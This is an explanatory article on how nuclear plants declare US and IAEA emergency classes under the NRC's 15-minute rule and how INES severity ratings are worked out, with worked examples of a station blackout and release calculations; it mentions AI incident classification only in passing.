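# Nuclear emergency classes and the INES severity scale, and the parallel problem of classifying AI events

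## What the two nuclear classification schemes are for

When something goes wrong at a nuclear power plant, plant staff, emergency services and people living nearby need to know what to do now, while the press, the wider public and other governments want to know how serious it was. The nuclear sector uses emergency classes for the first purpose and the INES severity scale for the second.

Nuclear emergency classes are a few graded levels, each tied to response actions planned in advance. The plant declares one of them during an event. The classes differ from country to country, and the United States uses four. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from Level 0 to Level 7 and grades an event by its consequences or by how much it weakened safety. The two schemes are easy to confuse because both attach a short label to an event and rank worse events higher. Governments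 and companies designing schemes for AI incidents face the same two questions of how to respond during an event and how to grade its severity.

### The physical background

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core, an assembly of metal-clad fuel rods. Water flowing through the core carries the heat away. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power and falls to about half a per cent after a day. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is about 15 megawatts, enough to boil off about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

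A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, which usually requires pumps, water and electricity. If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils away and the exposed fuel overheats, breaks its cladding and may melt. This generally takes time. In its *Draft Emergency Action Level Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed several hours for the response to one such sequence, a loss of coolant followed by failure of the emergency cooling system. During those hours, people outside the plant may not have received any radiation, and there is still time to evacuate them.

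Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the outside world: the fuel cladding, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor. A radioactive release happens when material gets past all three. The unit for the amount released is the becquerel, which is one atomic nucleus decaying per second. This is a tiny quantity, so figures for large releases are in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of becquerels.

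Dose measures the radiation a person's body has received, weighted for the harm it is likely to do. It is given in sieverts (older US documents use the rem, a hundredth of a sievert). The same release can produce very different doses, depending on the wind, how far away people are, and whether they were indoors or had already left.

Sheltering and evacuation are protective actions, steps that reduce people's exposure to radiation. But evacuating a large population in a hurry can also hurt people whom the radiation would never have reached. An emergency scheme can fail by moving people too late or by moving them unnecessarily. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC argues for reserving prompt, predetermined evacuation for the most severe events, so that protective actions do more good than harm.

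Engineers rely on defence in depth, arranging successive safety provisions so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, the emergency power supply of one reactor failed, and power came back before the core was uncovered. Nobody was hurt, but the plant had lost part of its safety margin. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, lists the event at INES Level 2.

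### The four US emergency classes

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* page defines each class by both the condition of the plant and the response it calls for. It measures releases against the Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides, which are projected doses at which officials should consider sheltering or evacuating people. The last column of the table gives the frequencies the NRC expected in 1979, with a warning that they were very uncertain.

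| Class | Situation | What the declaration sets in motion | Expected frequency per reactor (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Plant safety may be declining, or there are signs of a security threat. No release needing off-site action is likely unless safety systems degrade further. | Staff take the first steps of a response and stand ready. | Once or twice a year |
| Alert | Plant safety has declined substantially, or could. Any release should be far below the guides. | Emergency personnel become available, and off-site authorities receive current information. | Once in 10 to 100 years |
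| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of functions that protect the public have happened or are likely. Any release should stay below the guides beyond the site boundary. | Response centres fill, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation take up their posts. | Once in 100 to 5,000 years |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or soon will, or attackers have denied staff physical control of the plant. Doses off site could exceed the guides. | Predetermined protective actions for the public begin. | Less than once in about 5,000 years |

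Most of the emergency classes are about preparation. The NRC explained in 1979 that the two lowest classes give early notice of minor events that operator error or further equipment failure could make worse, or that might be the first sign of something bigger. A plant that declares an Alert and then recovers has called people to their posts who turned out not to be needed, but this is not a false alarm in the ordinary sense. The NRC considered even the unneeded notifications useful as unscheduled tests of the communication links.

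The plant assigns the class itself. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, for example, the West Virginia Emergency Management Division's *BVPS Emergency Classifications and Emergency Action Levels* (2018) makes the plant's Emergency Director responsible for declaring an Alert. The director uses emergency action levels (EALs), which are preset observable conditions that each require a particular class when met.

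These classes came out of the reforms that followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted. The President's Commission, a 12-member panel appointed two weeks later to investigate, called it the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power. Even before the accident, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had urged the NRC to license no new plant without approved emergency plans for the surrounding area, as the NRC acknowledged when it proposed new planning rules.

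The NRC began formally reconsidering emergency planning in June 1979 and issued the four classes for interim use that September. They replaced an earlier set in the NRC's own guidance. The third class was at first called "Site Emergency".

A 2026 NRC proposal may soon change the scheme. A General Emergency now promptly starts precautionary protective actions within a planning zone that reaches about 10 miles (16 km) from the reactor. Under the proposal, zones would generally range from about 2 to 10 miles, and the smallest reactors' zones could end at the site boundary. A performance-based rule that now covers only small and novel designs would also become an option for all reactor types. That rule, the eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors*, requires response teams to show that they can classify a malfunction, but it does not name the four classes.

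The proposal would still count classification among the most essential functions of emergency preparedness, so emergencies would still be classified even where the familiar names were no longer used. The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different, narrower rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

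### The seven INES levels

INES has a name for each level, chosen for use with the public. In the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives them as follows:

- Level 1: anomaly
- Level 2: incident
- Level 3: serious incident
- Level 4: accident with local consequences
- Level 5: accident with wider consequences
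- Level 6: serious accident
- Level 7: major accident

Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Events with no safety significance are rated Level 0, below the scale. The designers intended each step up to represent an event about ten times as severe. The 1986 Chernobyl accident was rated Level 7 and Three Mile Island Level 5, while an event in which radiation kills one person is rated Level 4. Events at the bottom of the scale are much more common. ASN counts more than a hundred Level 1 events a year in France alone.

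The country where an event happens assigns the level voluntarily. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page, almost 80 states have appointed National Officers, who handle ratings and share them abroad. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* page explains that the NRC does not require American plants to rate events or use INES in their notifications. Instead, the NRC has committed to sending the IAEA ratings for events that are at Level 2 or above or that attract international interest.

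INES was created to give authorities a common way of explaining to the public how much a nuclear accident mattered, which they had lacked when several accidents in the 1980s drew international press attention. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2010) places the scale's creation in the aftermath of Chernobyl. Experts convened by the IAEA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) Nuclear Energy Agency drew it up in 1990, using experience with similar scales in France and Japan.

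French accounts give France a larger share of the credit and slightly different dates. The French regulator, ASN, describes a French trial that began in spring 1988 with strong backing from Pierre Desgraupes, vice-chairman of France's High Council for Nuclear Safety and Information. Another ASN page, *The INES scale of nuclear incidents and accidents*, dates the French scale to 1987 and its international introduction to 1991. These dates are consistent if France devised its scale in 1987 and began testing it in 1988, and the experts' 1990 work came into general use in 1991.

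At first the scale covered only nuclear power plants. The IAEA and its partners later extended it to other civil nuclear installations, and then to the transport, storage and use of radioactive material, including lost hospital or industrial sources that turn up in scrap metal. It does not cover military activities or deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation.

The purpose of INES stayed the same throughout. *Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale Turns 20* (Verlini, 2011) quotes Rejane Spiegelberg Planer, the scale's coordinator at the IAEA, on the rumours and misunderstandings that can affect public perception even of an event that harmed nobody. The article also likens INES to the Richter scale. The comparison is fair because people use an earthquake's magnitude to understand how big it was, not to decide whether to leave a building.

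### Retrospective does not mean late

An INES level is retrospective in the sense that it grades an event by what the event has done so far, or by how far it has weakened safety. The rating need not be slow to arrive.

INES was designed partly for speed. The IAEA asks countries to communicate promptly, because people will speculate if they do not, and encourages them to share significant events internationally within 24 hours if possible. When the facts are still unclear, it recommends a provisional rating, followed later by a final rating and an explanation of any difference. Revisions are therefore normal, but the public can see a large one, such as the rise from Level 3 to Level 7 after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, as an admission that the first rating was wrong.

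Even a provisional INES rating issued in the first hours is based on what has already happened. The IAEA says that if a plant has had no significant release but will have one unless someone regains control, the provisional level is likely to reflect only what has occurred so far. Suppose a reactor has lost all cooling and its staff expect the core to start melting within two hours. The expected melting is a reason to declare a General Emergency at once, since that class covers core damage that will shortly happen, but it does not count towards the INES level until it happens.

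The NRC's emergency classes cover events that have already occurred as well as predicted ones, and an Unusual Event may be over by the time the plant declares it. Assigning an emergency class is still real-time classification, the sorting of an event while it is under way, because people use the result to decide what to do next. A declaration made an hour late still serves that purpose, but poorly.

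The IAEA warns against confusing INES with emergency classification or using it to decide response actions. It also tells those who rate an event to disregard the size of the emergency response. Authorities sometimes evacuate people as a precaution before a release that turns out to be small. That can be a sound decision given what they knew, but it does not make the event more severe.

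## How a nuclear plant declares an emergency class within minutes

At a US nuclear power plant, engineers draw up a list of emergency action levels (EALs) in advance. When something goes wrong, the staff on shift compare what they see with that list and declare the highest class that applies. The NRC requires plants to be able to do this within 15 minutes.

### The wording of the four US classes

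American plants base their lists on guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NRC's definitions of the classes appear in NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012). All four cover events that "are in progress or have occurred". Besides the expected releases described earlier, they differ in what those events must involve:

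- A Notification of Unusual Event needs signs of "a potential degradation of the level of safety of the plant", or of a security threat.
- An Alert needs an "actual or potential substantial degradation" of safety, or an attack that probably threatens lives on the site or damages its equipment.
- A Site Area Emergency needs "actual or likely major failures" of the plant functions that protect the public, or an attack that could disable the equipment behind those functions or keep staff from reaching it.
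- A General Emergency needs "actual or imminent substantial core degradation or melting" that could also cost the plant its containment, or an attack that takes physical control of the plant away from its staff.

A plant can declare an emergency class before damage happens because the class definitions use the words "potential", "likely" and "imminent". The wording is stricter for the higher classes. A potential loss of safety is enough for an Unusual Event, while a General Emergency requires core damage that has happened or is about to. The threshold for a General Emergency is higher because declaring one sets protective actions in motion, which carry risks of their own, whereas declaring an Unusual Event does little harm if nothing follows.

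A plant can declare a General Emergency before any radioactive release, even while the containment is undamaged. Once the core is badly damaged, nobody can reliably predict whether the containment will hold, so NEI does not accept an intact containment as a sufficient reason to stay at a Site Area Emergency.

Plants apply the top three definitions partly by counting how many barriers around the fuel have failed or may fail, and partly by projecting the dose to a person at or beyond the site boundary. The doses below are in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert.

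| Class | State of the three barriers | Projected off-site dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Fuel cladding or cooling system lost or potentially lost | Above 0.1 mSv |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two barriers lost or potentially lost | Above 1 mSv |
| General Emergency | Two barriers lost, and the third lost or potentially lost | Above 10 mSv |

Either measure alone is enough. The dose measure also covers accidents that bypass the barriers, such as damage to used fuel in a storage pool.

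Instruments can't measure a future dose, so engineers calculate in advance which reading on a plant's radiation monitors would correspond to each threshold. They have to assume a particular mix of radioactive material and particular weather. In a summary of its latest changes to the guidance, NEI (2024) warns that the real dose may be higher or lower, and tells staff to prefer a calculation from actual conditions once they have one.

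### The IAEA's classes

The IAEA's safety requirements for emergencies, published in 2015 and known as GSR Part 7, set out a similar ladder for nuclear facilities in any country:

- General Emergency: the situation warrants protective actions both on and off the site.
- Site Area Emergency: it warrants protective actions on the site and in its vicinity, while responders prepare for action further away.
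- Facility Emergency: it warrants protective actions at the facility and on the site, but none off the site.
- Alert: it warrants steps to assess the problem and limit its possible consequences at the facility.

The IAEA defines its classes by where people need protection, while the American definitions start from the condition of the plant and the release that staff expect. An Alert is the lowest of these IAEA classes but the second-lowest American one, and the United States has no Facility Emergency. Within the United States, "Site Area Emergency" has a different meaning at fuel factories and similar sites, which use only two classes. There, the NRC applies the term to events that could lead to a release requiring an off-site response.

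The IAEA classes apply whatever started the emergency, whether a natural disaster, a human error, an equipment failure or an attack. The American definitions also cover attacks, which INES leaves out. People near the plant need the same protection from a release whether an attack or an accident caused it.

### From initiating condition to response

A plant's list has two layers, initiating conditions and EALs. An initiating condition describes in general terms an event or state that fits the definition of a class. One initiating condition for an Unusual Event is the loss of all off-site power to the emergency buses, the switchboards that feed the safety equipment, for 15 minutes or longer. An EAL makes this condition something staff can check by naming their plant's own buses. Once conditions reach the EAL, staff treat the initiating condition as met and declare the class.

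An EAL can be a reading, such as the water level in the reactor, or an event, such as an earthquake. It can also depend on a calculation or a laboratory result, but only if staff can get the answer in time to use it. In 2024 NEI dropped an EAL that relied on samples of contaminated water, because collecting and analysing them could take several hours. By then, any release large enough to matter would already have reached another EAL.

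The same fault can lead to different classes depending on the state of the reactor. Under the 2012 guidance, a plant that is down to its last source of alternating-current (AC) power declares an Alert if the reactor is running or still hot, but only an Unusual Event if it is already cold. NEI has since removed the Unusual Event for this fault because a cold reactor has plenty of water around it and staff have more time to act.

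Control-room operators usually consult the list first, when they have other urgent work and little help. Emergency directors, who work in separate response centres with advisers, take over later. A draft of the 2024 edition of NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* suggests putting the EALs on a wallboard. It also recommends reminders in the operating procedures, because operators under stress may forget to check for an emergency.

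Before classifying an event, staff confirm that a reading is genuine, for instance by checking a second instrument. If conditions meet several EALs, they declare the highest class among them, so two Alerts do not make a Site Area Emergency. Planned maintenance that briefly produces an EAL condition does not require a declaration if the work goes as expected and stays within the plant's licence. In unforeseen situations, the director can use judgement and compare events directly with the class definitions.

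After the declaration, the plant notifies state and local authorities, who decide whether to alert the public and what to tell people to do. They know from the class name alone which part of their plan to start, so they don't have to diagnose the reactor themselves.

### The 15-minute rule

The NRC asked for prompt declarations long before it legally required them. In 1985 it warned plants about two cases in which staff had declared an emergency, or notified the authorities, far too late. In 1995 it told its inspectors that 15 minutes was a reasonable goal for declaring an emergency, and the industry later adopted the same figure in a voluntary performance indicator.

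Plants reported good results in drills and exercises but did less well in real events. In its 2011 final rule, *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations*, the NRC counted 13 times between 2000 and 2009 when a plant declared an actual emergency too late or not at all.

That is a small number for an industry with 104 reactors. The lapses involved Unusual Events and Alerts, none of which called for protective actions. But the NRC thought the same weakness could also delay a more serious declaration, leaving responders and equipment out of position when the public needed them. It concluded that the voluntary indicator had not solved the problem and that new guidance would not help without a requirement behind it.

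Under the 2011 rule, a plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when plant operators have indications that conditions have passed an EAL. Staff must declare the emergency as soon as they have identified the right class, even if time remains. A separate requirement gives them another 15 minutes after the declaration to notify state and local authorities, so up to half an hour can pass between the first clear indication and the notification.

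Any time a leak went on before anyone could have detected it does not count. A plant also cannot delay the start of the clock by waiting for a manager. NEI interprets "plant operator" as any staff member qualified to check the readings and compare them with the EALs. If an EAL depends on a laboratory analysis, the clock starts when the result is available.

Many EALs apply only to conditions that have lasted for a set time, often 15 minutes, to exclude momentary faults. The 15 minutes allowed for classifying the event run at the same time as that period. If a power failure has to last 15 minutes to count as an emergency, staff should be ready to declare at about the 15th minute, not the 30th. If they can tell earlier that the power will stay off that long, they should declare sooner.

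The NRC chose 15 minutes because it thought trained staff could classify an emergency in that time, and because a delay of that length would have little effect on the overall response.

The NRC deliberately required a capability rather than an inflexible deadline, because operators in a real accident may have something more urgent to do for public safety than complete a classification. It can accept a late declaration if state and local authorities still had the opportunity to protect people and the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause of the delay. Plants have to demonstrate the capability beforehand. According to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)*, they need documented processes for classification and notification that staff can carry out in no more than 15 minutes.

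Staff may not use the 15 minutes as a grace period to delay a declaration while they try to repair the fault. They may still correct a problem quickly in the ordinary course of their work. Suppose a reactor shuts down and the backup pumps that should feed water to its steam generators fail to start. The loss of cooling is an Alert condition. If an operator follows the emergency procedure and starts the pumps by hand before the director has finished classifying the event, NEI considers that EAL no longer met, and the plant need not declare the Alert. The director must keep classifying in the meantime, because slowing down to give the operator a chance would be using the grace period that the NRC forbids.

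The time limits have stayed the same while the lists of EALs have changed. The NRC's guide *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (September 2025) repeats the 15-minute notification requirement and endorses NEI's 2024 edition. That edition removes several minor Unusual Events, including small coolant leaks and the loss of some control-room displays. NEI argues that staff can handle these without activating the emergency plan. Plants that adopt it will send fewer of the early notices about minor events that the NRC valued in 1979.

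Details of the new edition are still under discussion. In June, Young (2026) asked in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* how one Site Area Emergency condition applies to boiling-water reactors.

### Example: a plant loses power

The plant and times in this example are invented, but the thresholds come from NEI's 2012 edition. The plant has two lines to the grid and two emergency diesel generators. Its engineers have calculated that it can cope for four hours without AC power, while a steam-driven pump controlled from batteries keeps the core covered with water. Real coping periods vary between plants.

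| Time | What happens | Class | Authorities notified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A storm cuts both grid lines. The reactor shuts down and both diesel generators start. | None yet | |
| 10:15 | Off-site power has been out for 15 minutes. | Unusual Event | 10:30 |
| 10:40 | One generator fails, leaving a single source of AC power. | Unusual Event | |
| 10:55 | The plant has depended on that single source for 15 minutes. | Alert | 11:10 |
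| 11:20 | The second generator fails. The plant has no AC power, and its four-hour coping period begins. | Alert | |
| 11:35 | The plant has had no AC power for 15 minutes. | Site Area Emergency | 11:50 |
| 13:00 | The repair crew and the grid operator both report that power is unlikely to return before 17:00. | Site Area Emergency | |
| 13:05 | The director concludes that power will probably not return by 15:20, when the coping period ends. | General Emergency | 13:20 |
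| 14:30 | The grid operator restores both lines earlier than expected. The core is undamaged. | General Emergency | |
| 16:00 | Staff have confirmed that power and cooling are stable. | Emergency ended | |

The NRC calls the situation from 11:20 onwards a station blackout. If the grid lines and both generators had all failed at 10:00, the staff would have skipped the two lowest classes and declared a Site Area Emergency by about 10:15.

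The General Emergency is based on a forecast. At 13:05 the core is covered, no radioactive material has escaped, and the plant can cope for another two and a quarter hours. But the 2012 threshold depends on whether staff are likely to restore power within the coping period, and NEI calls for a realistic estimate. The director should not delay the declaration for a repair that is unlikely to work. Declaring early gives the authorities as much time as possible to protect people, in this case at least two hours before the core's cooling becomes doubtful. The INES rating of the same blackout would not depend on the forecast.

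The plant could also have reached a General Emergency without the forecast if there were signs that heat was building up in the core, or if it lost both AC power and the vital batteries for 15 minutes. NEI added the EAL for losing both because of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Under the 2024 edition, the same plant would probably have stayed at a Site Area Emergency. NEI removed the coping period from this threshold and kept only the signs of inadequate core cooling. It reasoned that the end of the calculated coping period matters less now that American plants must have extra means of handling accidents more severe than those they were designed for.

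The change makes an unnecessary evacuation less likely. But if the extra equipment also failed, the authorities would have less warning than under the old threshold, unless the director used judgement to declare a General Emergency sooner.

### Raising, ending and retracting a class

Staff raise the class when conditions reach a higher EAL. Under the 2012 guidance, they also raise it when the director judges that conditions are about to reach one. Acting early matters most at the higher classes because it gives people more time to carry out protective actions.

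They can lower or end the class once the condition that triggered it no longer exists and the plant has met its own requirements for doing so. NEI recommended in 2012 that plants end a General Emergency and move into recovery without stepping down through the lower classes. The plant in the example does this at 16:00.

Sometimes staff discover that they missed an emergency and that the condition has already passed. They then report the event to the NRC within an hour of the discovery and inform state and local agencies, instead of declaring a class. Declaring an Alert at that point would call people to their posts with nothing to do. If staff notice a brief event when it happens, such as an earthquake, the 2012 guidance requires them to declare it even if it is over before they finish classifying it.

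When a plant ends an emergency, it still accepts that one occurred. If later information shows that there was no emergency, for example because a sensor was faulty, the plant can retract the notification. Inspectors can still examine how the staff responded. They judge the classification by what the operators could have known at the time, and NEI treats anything learned afterwards as irrelevant to that judgement.

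The same standard applies to the General Emergency declared at 13:05. The best estimate at the time was that power would return too late, so the director applied the EAL correctly, even though everyone knew by 14:30 that it had returned in time. If people were hurt while evacuating, the declaration would have done real harm, and that might be a reason to change the threshold, but it would not make the director's decision a mistake.

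## How an INES rating is worked out

Specialists at the national regulator usually assign INES ratings. For the same power loss, they would consider how much radioactive material escaped, what happened to the fuel, and how close the plant came to an accident.

The IAEA's 2008 manual turns these questions into three criteria. Raters judge an event on each one that applies and keep the highest result, so an event that reaches Level 2 on one criterion and Level 3 on another is a Level 3 event. Finally, they check that the result fits the general description of that level.

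| Criterion | What raters look at | Highest level it can give |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | The size of a release, or the doses people received | 7 |
| Radiological barriers and controls | Damaged fuel, or radioactive material and radiation loose inside the site | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Which safety provisions failed and which still worked | 3 |

The defence-in-depth criterion stops at Level 3 because it covers events that only made an accident more likely. The barriers criterion stops at Level 5 because it covers material that has escaped from where it belongs but is still on the site. Ratings above Level 5 therefore depend on what reached people or the environment, which in practice means the size of the release. The dose rules allow Level 6 if radiation kills more than about 30 people, but only a release can be rated Level 7.

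### Measuring a release

A reactor accident releases a mixture of substances, and a terabecquerel of one can do far more harm than a terabecquerel of another. Raters therefore multiply the activity of each substance by a factor from the manual to get its iodine-131 equivalent, the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same effective dose. They then add up the results.

The factor is 40 for caesium-137, 20 for strontium-90, 3 for caesium-134 and 10,000 for plutonium-239. Noble gases such as xenon, which often make up much of a release, count as effectively zero. The IAEA describes its choice of iodine-131 as the reference isotope as somewhat arbitrary, made because INES began with power plants, where iodine-131 is usually one of the more significant substances released.

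Suppose a reactor releases 100 TBq of iodine-131, 20 TBq of caesium-137 and 5,000 TBq of xenon. The sum is:

(100 × 1) + (20 × 40) + (5,000 × 0) = 900 TBq

Level 5 covers releases from about 500 TBq to about 5,000 TBq, so this is a Level 5 release. The caesium contributes 800 of the 900 TBq, although its activity was only a fifth of the iodine's. A rater with measurements of the iodine alone would have arrived at Level 4.

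The table lists all the release levels. The examples come from the manual's worked cases, which the IAEA based on real accidents and modified slightly.

| Level | Iodine-131 equivalent | Protective action the IAEA expects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens of TBq to about 500 TBq | Probably none beyond local food controls | |
| 5 | About 500 to 5,000 TBq | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation | Windscale, UK, 1957: 1,300 to 2,300 TBq |
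| 6 | About 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | Very likely sheltering and evacuation | Kyshtym, Russia, 1957: about 20,500 TBq |
| 7 | More than about 50,000 TBq | Very likely sheltering and evacuation | Chernobyl, 1986: 5.4 million TBq |

The definitions deliberately use approximate boundaries, such as "hundreds to thousands of terabecquerels", because early estimates of a release can only be rough. The IAEA suggests the round figures in a footnote so that countries read the definitions in the same way. Even with wide bands, revising an estimate near a boundary can easily change the rating. The 900 TBq release would drop to Level 4 if it turned out to be half as large, but it would have to be more than five times as large to reach Level 6.

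Level 7 has no upper limit, so a release of 60,000 TBq would get the same rating as Chernobyl's, which was more than a hundred times the level's lower boundary.

### Where the factor of 40 comes from

The IAEA calculated its factors by imagining an adult in the path of the release. This person breathes the contaminated air as it passes and then lives for 50 years on ground where some of the material has settled. The total dose has two parts:

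dose = (dose per becquerel inhaled × breathing rate) + (speed at which the material settles × 50-year dose from the ground)

For the same exposure to contaminated air, the two substances compare as follows, in trillionths of a sievert:

| | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|
| From breathing the air | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| From the ground over 50 years | 2.7 | 195 |
| Total | 5.1 | 208 |

The factor for caesium-137 is about 40, which is 208 divided by 5.1. Most of the difference comes from material deposited on the ground, because iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days and is nearly gone within a few months, whereas caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half. For contamination inside a building, the IAEA counts only what workers would inhale, and the factor for caesium-137 is 0.6.

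The calculation leaves out contaminated food because it assumes the authorities will restrict it in time to prevent significant doses. If they act too late, the real dose from a release could be considerably higher than its iodine-131 equivalent indicates.

These factors apply only to releases into the air from nuclear facilities. For leaks into water or spills on the ground, raters use the doses to people, because the effect of a liquid release depends too much on the site for the IAEA to give general factors. Releases from medical or industrial sources have their own thresholds.

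### Why large accidents are rated by release

The IAEA decided against rating large releases by the doses people received because doses depend on the weather and on how well the authorities protect people. A successful evacuation, for example, lowers the doses without making the accident any smaller.

One of the manual's worked cases shows the difference. The fuel at a nuclear power station overheats and about half of the fuel pins fail. Local police immediately evacuate everyone within 2 km, and nobody receives more than 1 mSv. The release is about 20 TBq, made up of 2 TBq of iodine-131, 1 TBq of caesium-137 and noble gases. This is equivalent to 42 TBq of iodine-131, which the IAEA accepts as Level 4. By dose alone, the event would be Level 0, even though the plant had lost much of its fuel cladding and contaminated its surroundings.

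Because of this choice, the level is a poor measure of the harm done. A release of 900 TBq is Level 5 whether it blows out to sea or drifts over a city.

Ratings for smaller events do depend on dose. A single death from radiation makes an event at least Level 4, more than three deaths make it Level 5, and more than about 30 make it Level 6. A non-fatal radiation injury, such as a burn, makes it at least Level 3. If a member of the public receives more than 10 mSv, the event is at least Level 2. The minimum rises to Level 3 if ten or more people receive that dose, and to Level 4 if a hundred or more do.

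In the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and four people died. The amount of caesium-137 released was far below the Level 4 threshold for sources, but under these rules the four deaths made the accident Level 5.

Raters include the effect of any protective action when they estimate doses. Moving people away quickly can therefore lower the rating of an event too small to be rated by the size of its release. The principle that evacuation should not affect the result applies to the size of a release, but not to the whole scale.

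### Damage that stays inside the plant

The containment held during the Three Mile Island accident. In the manual's account, more than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, and nobody off the site could have received more than 0.8 mSv. The accident would be a minor event if rated only by release or dose. It would be Level 3 if rated only by defence in depth, the same as an event in which a plant came close to damaging its core.

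The barriers criterion closes this gap. If more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, or the same share of the core's radioactive content escapes from the fuel, the event is Level 5. It is Level 4 if more than about 0.1 per cent of the core's radioactive content escapes from the fuel. The state of the cooling system and the containment does not affect the rating.

The rating under this criterion depends on how much of the core's content escapes, not just on how many fuel rods fail. In another worked case, 200 of a reactor's 3,400 rods, or about 6 per cent, have leaked. Only the gas and other material collected in the gaps inside those rods has escaped, about 0.06 per cent of the core's content. The event therefore stays at Level 0 under this criterion, although it would be rated higher under defence in depth.

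Nobody can look inside a damaged core during an accident, so the IAEA advises plants and regulators to agree in advance on symptoms that would indicate each degree of fuel damage, such as radiation readings in the containment. Plants prepare their EALs in a similar way, also to reach a result quickly, but the symptoms used for an INES rating indicate damage that has already happened.

The criterion also covers large spills and high radiation levels inside a facility. A radiation level above 50 mSv an hour in an ordinary working area is Level 2, and one above 1,000 mSv an hour is Level 3, even if no worker was there. This applies only to major facilities, where a release of Level 5 or higher is possible in principle.

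Because raters keep only the highest result, very different events can get the same rating. Three Mile Island is Level 5 because its core melted, though most of the radioactive material stayed in the plant. Windscale is also Level 5, but for a substantial release. Level 4 includes the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, where radiation killed workers, and the 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in France, where fuel melted but nothing escaped from the site.

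### Rating a near miss

The defence-in-depth criterion measures how close a plant came to an accident. It is needed because most events at nuclear plants injure nobody and release no radioactive material. If raters looked only at actual consequences, they would rate nearly all of these events at Level 0, whether the event was a trivial fault or a near-accident.

For a reactor that was running when the event began, raters start with the initiator, which is an occurrence that forces safety systems to act. They sort it by how often the plant's designers assumed it would happen:

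- Expected: more than once in 100 years of operation
- Possible: between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years
- Unlikely: once in 10,000 years or less

Raters then judge how well the plant could still perform the safety function that the initiator called for, such as cooling the fuel. "Full" means all the equipment provided for that function could work. The next category is the minimum that the operating limits allow while the plant is running. "Adequate" means at least one system could still perform the function, and "inadequate" means none could.

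| State of the safety function | Expected initiator | Possible initiator | Unlikely initiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimum allowed | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Inadequate | 3 or higher | 3 or higher | 3 or higher |

The bottom row covers events in which an accident has happened, and raters must also look at its actual consequences. Where the table offers two levels, they choose between them based on how much spare protection was left. If one more failure would have caused an accident, they choose Level 3.

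An event can also reach Level 3 without an initiator. Suppose a plant discovers that all its diesel generators have been out of order for a month. The grid supply never failed, so nobody needed them, but a grid failure during that month was fairly likely and would have caused an accident if the plant had no other protection. The IAEA would probably put this at Level 3. If the unavailable equipment protected only against an unlikely initiator, the event would be Level 1.

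An initiator's rarity therefore raises the rating if the initiator happens, because the plant failed to prevent something that should almost never occur. If the initiator does not happen, its rarity lowers the rating because an accident was less likely.

Raters can add one level if the event exposed bad procedures, a poor attitude to safety among staff, or a single cause that could disable several systems. They can do this only once per event and cannot go above Level 3. The Forsmark event of 2006 reached Level 2 this way. A voltage surge disabled two of the plant's four battery-backed power supplies. The IAEA's worked case gives this a basic rating of Level 1, then adds a level because the same surge could easily have disabled all four.

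The maximum rating for defence in depth is lower at facilities where the worst possible accident would be less severe. If that accident would be Level 4, for example, the maximum is Level 2. For reactors already shut down and for most other facilities, raters count the remaining independent layers of protection instead of using the table above.

The IAEA's *The INES Scale* describes all ratings as retrospective, based on consequences that happened or could have happened. For defence in depth, raters ask how many more failures would have been needed for an accident, given the state the plant was in. They do not try to predict whether those failures are about to occur.

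### Rating the power loss

In the invented example from the previous section, a storm cut both grid lines at 10:00. The second of the plant's two diesel generators failed at 11:20, and grid power returned at 14:30 with the core undamaged.

There was no release and nobody received a dose, so the first criterion gives Level 0. The fuel was intact, so the barriers criterion also gives Level 0. The rating therefore depends on the remaining criterion, defence in depth.

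The loss of grid power, which the IAEA classes as an expected initiator, was the initiator here rather than the storm, because raters use the effect of a natural hazard on the plant. The safety function was cooling the fuel. Both generators had failed, but the steam-driven pump kept the core covered, and power returned 50 minutes before the end of the four-hour coping period. Cooling was therefore adequate, and the table gives Level 2 or 3.

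Level 3 fits better because from 11:20 the plant depended on one pump and the batteries that controlled it. If either had failed, the plant would have had no AC power to run a replacement. The rating cannot go higher, even if investigators later find that one mistake disabled both generators.

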